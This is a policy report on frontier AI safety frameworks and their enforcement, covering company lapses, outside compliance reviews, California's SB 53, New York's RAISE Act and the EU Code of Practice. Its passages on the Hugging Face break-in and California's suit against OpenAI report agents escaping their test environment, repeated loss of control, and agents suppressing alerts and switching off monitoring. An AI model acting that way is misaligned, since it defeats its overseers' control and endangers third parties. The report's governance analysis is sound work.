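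In Seoul, companies promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. When the deadline came, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not done everything they promised.

xAI's record shows why reviewers need to compare versions as well as read the latest one. According to SaferAI, the company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although its framework promised to share such results. Grok 4 also exceeded the thresholds for hacking ability in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds. Someone who checked Grok 4 only against the final text would find no threshold for it to have crossed.

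#### Anthropic's account of its own lapses

Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024 and reported four ways in which it had fallen short of the full letter of the rules:

- It finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the test tasks named in the policy with others it considered better, without first amending the policy, which one reading of the text required.
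- Some evaluations left out basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one field, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer that the policy then required.

The company said that all four posed minimal risk. This is easy to believe about the three-day delay, which Anthropic says gave staff time to improve the tests. The missing methods matter more, because a model that gets one attempt at a problem may fail where it would have succeeded with ten. A developer that sees only the failure may conclude that the model is further from a threshold than it is. Anthropic disclosed the gap in an internal report and thought it unlikely that the tests had greatly underestimated its models' abilities.

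Anthropic responded to the missing methods by starting to track such gaps. In the other three cases it changed the policy. It concluded that it needed more flexibility and a better process for monitoring compliance. Some of the rules were probably bad, and Anthropic deserves some credit for looking for its own mistakes and publishing them. But Anthropic itself decided what counted as a lapse, how serious it was and whether to change its behaviour or the rule. An outside reviewer could have made at least the first two judgments with less at stake.

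### What public documents leave out

Reviews based on public documents also tend to be out of date. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. xAI's current framework took effect on 30 June, after the Future of Life Institute had stopped collecting evidence for its July index.

The institute also has to assume that companies' official reports are true, and it can't assess how well they protect their weights. In July it ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad testing and varied outside testers. The Hugging Face break-in happened the same month. The panel had noticed part of the problem. It had learned from OpenAI's survey answers that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad internal use, and it recommended assessing the risks of internal use beforehand. But the reviewers could not have learned from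 any public document that nobody was monitoring the model responsible for the break-in.

Employees can see such things and may report them if they feel able to. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, and both scored close to zero on standards for investigating reports. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated procedure that also lets staff ask informally whether something might violate its safety policy. This could help employees raise doubts they would hesitate to present as accusations.

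### Bringing in outside reviewers

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose that companies hire independent reviewers to check whether they follow their own frameworks. They distinguish this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework would control the risks if everyone followed it. A company could pass a compliance review even if its framework were inadequate.

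In a thorough compliance review, the reviewer turns the framework into a list of specific controls and checks each against internal records, technical systems and staff interviews. Homewood and colleagues suggest combining an accounting firm with AI specialists. Large accounting firms know how to check compliance and handle secrets, but have little experience of frontier AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know the models but had never done a compliance review when the proposal appeared. Both kinds of expertise would have helped catch Anthropic's lapses. An accountant could have found the late evaluation by comparing dates, but noticing the missing methods would have required someone who understands model testing.

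In the least demanding of the proposal's three versions, an accounting firm examines documents such as policies and organisation charts, and the company tells the public only that a review took place. This would be cheap but give outsiders almost no reason for confidence. In the most demanding version, reviewers return every year with access to technical systems, and the company publishes a summary and delays certain work until it complies in key areas.

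Such reviews could also help OpenAI and Anthropic fairly apply their rules that depend on rivals' safeguards, by confirming what those rivals are doing.

Outside review carries risks, though other industries have learned to manage some of them. Reviewers see sensitive systems, and Homewood and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later exploited it to reach Capital One's banking data. Companies can limit each reviewer's access and log what the reviewer reads. Making reviewers independent is harder, because a firm that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient. Employees may also stay silent if they fear retaliation or stand to gain from a product launch. And if a framework commits the company only to act "as appropriate", a reviewer has little to check.

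By late 2026, companies had adopted only parts of this. G42 had promised annual external audits of compliance with its framework. Anthropic had promised a review about once a year, limited to whether it followed its procedures. Its public log of policy changes listed no completed review up to May 2026. SaferAI found no other company with an equally firm commitment, and none of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic has since partly made this promise for the compulsory reviews of its Risk Reports.

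Outside review has made more progress on the substance of companies' safety claims. METR has published criticism of Anthropic's Risk Reports, and OpenAI allowed assessors to embed in the company in November. Such reviewers can find that the evidence for a safety claim is weak, which a procedural review would miss. But they examine only the subjects they and the company have agreed to cover, and an assessor who studies a model's alignment may not find out whether the company ran every test on time or obtained every approval its framework requires.

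## State laws in California and New York that bind companies to their own frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide what the framework promises. Since January 2026, the state's attorney general has been able to seek a fine against a company that ignores its own framework, whereas an outside reviewer can only criticise such a company. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, works in much the same way. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a law of this kind.

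### How SB 53 became a transparency law

In 2024, before SB 53, California's legislature passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required developers to use outside auditors and have a way to shut a model down completely, and it would have created a state board to oversee them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

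Newsom then convened a working group under three academic and policy leaders, and the group published its report in June 2025. The next month, Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was adding its recommendations to SB 53.

Legislators scaled the bill back again before it passed. To answer its opponents, they dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to update the law's coverage by regulation. The definition of a catastrophe, however, became broader. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths, while the final law sets the threshold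 at 50 deaths or serious injuries.

Anthropic supported SB 53. OpenAI opposed it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, also opposed the bill, and three more, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless it was amended. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's weakening to tech industry lobbying. The Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, 2025, *CA SB53*), and Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

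Elected legislators set the numerical thresholds that determine which companies and disasters the law covers, after hearing from experts, campaigners and the industry, but they did not set any capability thresholds. The public had the same influence as over any other bill, through their representatives and the civil society and labour groups that supported it.

### Which companies and harms it covers

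The law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, classifies developers by computation and revenue. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

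SB 53 requires only large developers to publish a framework. Smaller developers must publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report serious incidents. But the penalty clause covers only large developers, so the law sets no fine for a smaller company that ignores these duties.

A catastrophic risk, in the law's terms, is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

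- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

These conditions leave gaps. If a criminal uses a model to attack a power grid but supervises it closely throughout, the attack falls outside the second condition, however much damage it does. A thousand frauds of $2 million each would cost more than $1 billion in total, but they would not count because the loss would not come from a single incident.

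SB 53's definition also excludes information that people can already find in a similar form elsewhere, which is a kind of marginal risk test. However, the other source can't be a foundation model, the statute's term for a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't discount a risk because a rival's chatbot gives the same answers, whereas the companies' own marginal risk clauses can allow weaker safeguards when a rival's model is badly protected.

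### What the framework must contain

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects. These include capability thresholds, safeguards, third-party assessment, the security of model weights, and review before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

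The thresholds are those "used by the large frontier developer". According to the committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards", and developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. One company could set its biological threshold at helping a science graduate and another at replacing a world expert, and both would comply. xAI's current framework mentions risk tiers without defining them. Even that may satisfy the law, but the attorney general, and eventually a court, would decide.

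A company must review its framework every year and may change it at any time without outside approval. It must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Under its own stricter rule, Anthropic must publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect.

The duty to comply still limits what a company can do. xAI removed the hacking thresholds from its draft framework after releasing Grok 4, which exceeded them. A large developer that did this with a framework already in force would risk a penalty for the weeks between the release and the change. To avoid that, it would have to weaken the framework before the release and justify the change publicly, which is more embarrassing and easier for outsiders to notice.

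### Reports, employees and fines

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It doesn't have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally, but it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from that use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

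Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
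- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

Anyone may report an incident, but the office has to review only the reports that come from developers. All these reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office must produce an anonymized annual summary, so the public may learn how many incidents companies reported but not which companies had them. There are good reasons to keep details of a security failure from attackers, but the public can't use this system to check whether a particular company is keeping its promises.

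The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

Employees are the people most likely to notice a breach. SB 53 protects those who tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments that narrowed eligibility, and the committee's analysis confirms that legislators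 removed contractors from the protection.

Suppose an engineer with no safety duties discovers that nobody is monitoring a dangerous model. SB 53's special whistleblower protection doesn't cover her, but California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation. Under SB 53, if her employer's framework promises monitoring, the failure to monitor is now a violation she can report under that general law.

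A breach costs a large developer up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest companies in this class, which take in $500 million a year. SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Its maximum would therefore have started at about $10 million and risen with computing costs. A $1 million fine is unlikely to decide whether a company delays an important release, though a public finding that it broke its own safety rules might.

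### New York's version

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, because she thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments replaced much of the act's text with text from California's law but kept some of New York's own provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

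| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier models | More than 10^26 training operations | As in California |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | As in California |
| Framework | Publish and comply with it | Publish and adhere to it |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
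| Power to make detailed rules | Very limited | Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The 72-hour deadline comes from The Machine Herald's *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026), an AI-written analysis. The penalties are the ones Governor Hochul's office announced when she signed the law.

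The most important difference between the two states' laws may be the regulator. According to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, New York's Department of Financial Services has broad authority to make and enforce rules. California's legislators removed a similar power from their bill. The department might be able to require companies to define their thresholds more clearly without a new law, but how far it can go, and whether it will try, won't be clear until it writes its first rules. Federal pre-emption could undo both states' laws.

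### Most Claude models fall below the compute threshold

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. He credited better algorithms with most of the recent growth in what models can do.

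If Anthropic counts operations as the statute does, most of its 2026 models are not frontier models under California law. The law's main duties apply model by model, so even if Anthropic is a large frontier developer, its framework has to cover only its "frontier models". The same limit applies to the public report at release and to the duty to report incidents, although the law encourages companies to report incidents involving other models too. Anthropic publishes safety information about its models anyway, but the law doesn't require it to do so for most of them.

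A company that had never started training a model above the threshold would be exempt, whatever its revenue. Kaplan's use of "most" suggests that Anthropic has crossed the threshold at least once, and the company treats SB 53 as applying to it.

The statute counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, which closes one way around the threshold. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. But the text does not mention computation used to run experiments, to have a larger model write training data for a smaller one, or to run a finished model for hours on a problem.

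Each year, better algorithms reduce the computation needed to build an equally capable model. In Anthropic's example defining doubled progress, algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that once took 10^26 operations with about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. A threshold fixed at 10^26 operations would then no longer cover a model as capable as those legislators had in mind.

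The whistleblower section of California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by reference to any foundation model, not only frontier models, so an employee of a frontier developer can report a danger from a model below the frontier threshold.

A compute threshold is still easier to apply than a rule based on dangerous capabilities, which would depend on the same disputed tests that make the frameworks hard to enforce. SB 53 lists early and simple determination among the qualities a good definition should have. The threshold does badly on another listed quality, verification by outsiders. Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Outsiders who relied on those estimates could have wrongly believed that the law covered certain models.

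Before they voted, legislators were warned in the committee's analysis that more efficient training might reduce the computation needed for a dangerous model, and that compute might not remain the best measure. Newsom had made a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047, but he later signed a law with the same 10^26 figure. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, after hearing from academics, industry and others. It may propose criteria based on capabilities, but only the legislature can adopt them. One sensible change would be to keep using revenue and compute to decide which companies the law covers, but apply its duties to each company's most capable models, however it trained them.

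### Why companies keep two documents

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a voluntary safety policy and a separate document for regulators, partly because the law covers smaller disasters than the companies' own policies do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" for threats to humanity's existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". In a footnote, Anthropic declines to adopt any statutory definition and leaves the requirements of laws such as SB 53 to "separate compliance frameworks". It says it wants to keep the policy focused on the risks it considers most important.

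Anthropic meets its legal duties in California, New York and Europe through public documents that include its Frontier Compliance Framework. The framework probably differs most obviously from the company's voluntary policy in its treatment of cyberattacks. The voluntary policy's table of thresholds has no row for them, but under SB 53 an autonomous attack that causes more than $1 billion in damage is a catastrophic risk, so the compliance framework has to cover it.

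OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements. OpenAI's announcement (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and says it includes internal practices beyond what the law requires. The Frontier Governance Framework covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework. SB 53 doesn't mention manipulation, so OpenAI probably included it to meet the European requirements. The Preparedness Framework also tracks AI self-improvement, which isn't in the announcement's list of the new framework's risk areas, though that list may be incomplete.

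Keeping a voluntary policy separate from the framework required by law lets a company set ambitious goals without making each one a legal duty, but it also makes it less clear which promises are binding. SB 53 defines a framework by its function, as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a voluntary policy could count as one whatever the company calls it. A company would argue that it has already identified the document it wrote to comply with the law, and that a court shouldn't punish it for promising more elsewhere. Both readings are plausible. The ban on misleading statements may apply either way, since it covers what a company says about managing catastrophic risk outside its framework as well as in it.

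### Does a binding duty reward vague promises?

Under SB 53, a company that skips a test breaks the law only if it promised to run that test. A lawyer would therefore advise a company to promise less, or to qualify its promises with phrases such as "where appropriate". The law sets no minimum standard that would counteract this incentive.

Two companies have made their voluntary policies less demanding since SB 53 took effect. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, and by June xAI had removed the numbers from its rules for accepting risk. The timing fits the worry that companies will make their policies vaguer to avoid fines, but it is weak evidence. Anthropic instead attributed its change to ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the need for safeguards that no company could put in place alone. It also described SB 53 as the kind of law its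 policy had been meant to encourage. Because Anthropic already handled its legal duties separately, it had less reason to weaken the voluntary policy to avoid fines.

Some pressures discourage companies from weakening their frameworks. A company has to explain material changes in public, and customers and employees may prefer one with clear rules. A modest promise with legal force can also be worth more than an ambitious one that the company can drop. But these pressures would work better with a minimum standard or an independent audit, and legislators removed the audit requirements. Without either, a careful company that makes more promises also has more that it could be penalized for breaking.

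### The first alleged breach

In February 2026, the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had tracked the Seoul commitments, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The group said that OpenAI had released its new programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without following the safety commitments in the company's Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Sam Altman, the model was the first to reach the framework's High level for cybersecurity.

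OpenAI denied this, according to the headline of Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). In a summary by the news aggregator AllMind, OpenAI argued that the safeguards weren't necessary because the model lacked long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. If that summary is right, the two sides disagreed less about what OpenAI had done than about what its framework required. OpenAI wrote the framework before SB 53 existed and drafted it more loosely than a statute would be, which leaves room for such disputes. The watchdog could publicise its complaint but not sue under SB 53, because only the attorney general can seek the penalty.

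### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws much older than SB 53. One forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and the other lets public authorities act against a public nuisance, meaning something that endangers or obstructs a whole community.

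The deception claim alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to comply with its own internal policies. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped their test environment. He also says the company has admitted to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. He says it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. A court has yet to test these allegations.

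The nuisance claim is about danger to people who never dealt with OpenAI. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, California Attorney General Bonta argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from the company's experiments. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those that are allegedly risky. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, but the law preserves remedies under other laws.

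OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the incident, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. The first point is partly persuasive, since other developers also have trouble controlling their agents. But a common problem can still be foreseeable, and much of Bonta's case is about what OpenAI knew and what it told the public.

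If the deception claim succeeds, companies could face legal consequences for statements in their voluntary policies, even if those policies don't count as frameworks under SB 53. That would make promises more credible, but it would give companies another reason to word them cautiously.

#### Why SB 53 missed the break-in

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the Hugging Face attack and that Wiener considers this a mistake. The law's list of reportable incidents helps explain why the attack was not covered. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but nobody is known to have died or been injured. An incident that causes no harm is reportable only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke the deception, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.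 OpenAI could argue that breaking out of a test environment is not the same as deceiving the people who run it.

A later episode may come closer to meeting the definition. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. If agents did this deceptively, and the other conditions applied, OpenAI would have had 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services. Such reports are confidential, so the public cannot find out whether OpenAI filed one.

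By then OpenAI had changed its position on the law. In August, a month after the break-in, it asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards". *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) also reported the request. Legislators could close part of the gap by requiring companies to report a serious loss of control even if nobody is hurt. In 2025, while narrowing the bill to meet its opponents' objections, they limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

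## The European Union's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks, whatever they promise in their own frameworks. A company that makes modest promises and keeps them can comply with California's law, but it may not comply with the Act. A Code of Practice from July 2025 describes how developers can meet the Act's requirements. Companies still choose their own thresholds under the Code, but they must justify them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company or order it to withdraw a model.

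### Which models the heavier duties cover

The AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which means a risk that is specific to capabilities at or beyond the level of the most advanced models, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread widely. The developer must tell the Commission when it knows it is building such a model, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents.

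The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would escape the main duties in California but not in Europe. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, many of them far from the frontier. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, consider criteria based on capabilities, and give companies a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption.

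### What a company gains by signing

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the safety chapter is specific to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the AI Act apply whether or not a company signs. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Signatories that follow it get less paperwork and more legal certainty, while companies that don't sign have to prove compliance by other means.

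*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", so the AI Office could still find that a signatory had broken the law.

### From the framework to the decision to proceed

A signatory first writes a safety framework, which must set trigger points for quick tests throughout a model's life and describe the safeguards the company will need at each level of risk. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far, which could give the regulator some warning of a dangerous model before anyone has built it. As in the Seoul commitments, the company has to explain whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions, but it doesn't have to involve them.

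The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before it releases the model, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. At least once a year after release, the company must review whether the framework is adequate and whether staff have followed it. It must record any breaches and the reasons for them. This resembles the compliance review that Homewood and colleagues proposed, except that the company may conduct the review itself.

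#### Identifying and estimating risks

Every signatory must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

As a signatory, OpenAI has to assess manipulation even though it dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework.

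Companies must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples range from major accidents to discrimination and concentration of power. SaferAI had found that company frameworks almost never required such a search, so this rule addresses a weakness in them. A company can still conclude that none of these other risks is systemic.

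For each risk it identifies, the company develops scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Testing must be at least state of the art and include open-ended exploration for unexpected behaviour. The estimate can be a probability and an amount of damage in euros, or a word such as "moderate". The Code mentions surveys and community consultations as possible sources of information, but companies can choose other methods.

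#### Setting tiers and accepting risk

The company then defines risk tiers, the Code's equivalent of capability thresholds. For each of the four compulsory risks, the tiers must be measurable, describe what a model can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached. For example, a company might set one cyberattack tier at reliably exploiting known flaws and the next at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in hardened systems. Once a model could do the second, the company would need to define a higher tier. OpenAI's Astra has reached Critical, the highest cybersecurity level in the Preparedness Framework, so that framework alone would no longer satisfy the requirement for an unreached tier.

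A signatory must explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model, later changes can make the model more capable, and attackers can get around safeguards. Markus Anderljung, one of the vice-chairs who drafted the chapter, had co-written the paper by Koessler and colleagues on risk thresholds. The Code lets companies follow the paper's advice but doesn't set an acceptable probability or number of deaths.

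A company may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and assess the risks again before proceeding. Unlike Anthropic's current policy, this rule does not depend on what competitors do. Anthropic signed the Code, so it is still committed not to proceed with a model whose risks it considers unacceptable. How much this restrains Anthropic depends on the criteria it has written for acceptable risk.

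The Code uses a form of marginal risk in its security rules. A company doesn't have to meet them for a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since stealing the weaker model would gain an attacker little.

The Code's governance rules are more specific than most company frameworks. A company can satisfy them by, for example, having a board committee oversee systemic risk and an executive who does not run research or product development monitor how the company manages it. Signatories must describe who holds each responsibility, so Google's public framework would not give the AI Office enough detail. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concludes that companies most need clarification on this part of the commitment, and offers a detailed checklist.

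### Reports to the AI Office and external evaluation

Before releasing a model, a signatory prepares a Model Report. The report must give detailed reasons for considering the risks acceptable and list the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It also includes the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so that officials can see more than a score. The company may redact the copy it gives the AI Office only where national security law requires it, so it could not withhold evidence to protect its lead over competitors.

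The company sends the AI Office the report by release day, or up to 15 business days later if the Office has an interim version and believes the company is acting in good faith. The Office doesn't have to approve the report before the release. The company normally updates the report every six months for its most capable models.

If independent evaluators test a model before release, the company must provide any available reports from them and leave them in control of publishing their findings. A company that uses no outside evaluator must show that it qualifies for one of two exceptions. After release, the company must give a suitable number of evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business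 days. These protections are stronger than any SaferAI found in the twelve company frameworks. But the company sets the criteria for choosing the evaluators, and it can withhold post-release access if the model qualifies as at least as safe as one it has already assessed.

The public sees much less than the AI Office. Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may leave out sensitive commercial information.

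### Reporting incidents

The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. It runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.

| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
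| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days after that. California's SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, partly because nobody was hurt. The European rule has no such gap for cyberattacks, although lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers models still in testing.

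### Where the company chooses and where the regulator can object

Under the Code, companies define their own tiers, select the tests, set the safety margin and judge whether a model has crossed a tier. The AI Office can question each of these choices because companies must give their reasons. The Office can also run its own evaluation of a model and order the company to reduce the risk.

SB 53 would allow a company to set its biological tier at the point where a model can replace a world-class virologist. Under the Code, the AI Office could object that the company should act earlier, when a model can help a science graduate make a known weapon. It would have to argue that the tier was not "appropriate", which the Code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing and reducing systemic risk. This standard lets the AI Office respond to new evidence, but it also leaves companies unsure which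 tiers the office will accept.

xAI may be the clearest test. It signed the safety chapter and so promised measurable tiers, but its public framework doesn't define any. xAI may have given the AI Office a fuller version. If it hasn't, the AI Office has stronger grounds to object than California's attorney general does.

### Who wrote the Code

The Commission appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs to lead the drafting instead of writing the Code itself or leaving it to the companies. Three of the four working groups produced the safety chapter, led by three chairs and six vice-chairs. The chairs were the AI researchers Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio and the former Member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders, including companies, academics and campaign groups, joined the plenary, the forum for all participants.

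The drafters circulated successive texts over nine months. Participants and observers could comment on the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) in a written survey until 15 January 2025. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) announced another survey and further discussions for the final round, including separate workshops for model providers.

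Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence on politics, complained that the workshops gave large AI companies privileged access to the drafters. The best defence of the workshops is that providers know how they train and test models, and a rule that ignores those methods may be impossible to follow. But those companies had the most to gain from weaker rules, and other participants could not answer arguments they had not heard. The chairs said that they had used feedback from civil society and independent experts as well as from providers, and that the work had involved difficult trade-offs and legal constraints.

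Companies also objected to the rules. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. That month, more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in applying parts of the Act. The Commission refused to delay the Act's duties for general-purpose models, and those duties took effect in August.

The process was a consultation in which participants could comment on the drafts but the chairs decided what to change. It mainly reached organisations and experts with the time to follow long technical drafts, whereas a citizens' assembly would have recruited ordinary people by lot. Still, outsiders had more influence here than they have over the company frameworks, because they saw several drafts before the rules were final and the text was written by people who did not work for AI companies.

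### Who signed and who didn't

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright duties. It said that other parts of the Act and the Code would badly harm innovation, and called the copyright provisions an overreach.

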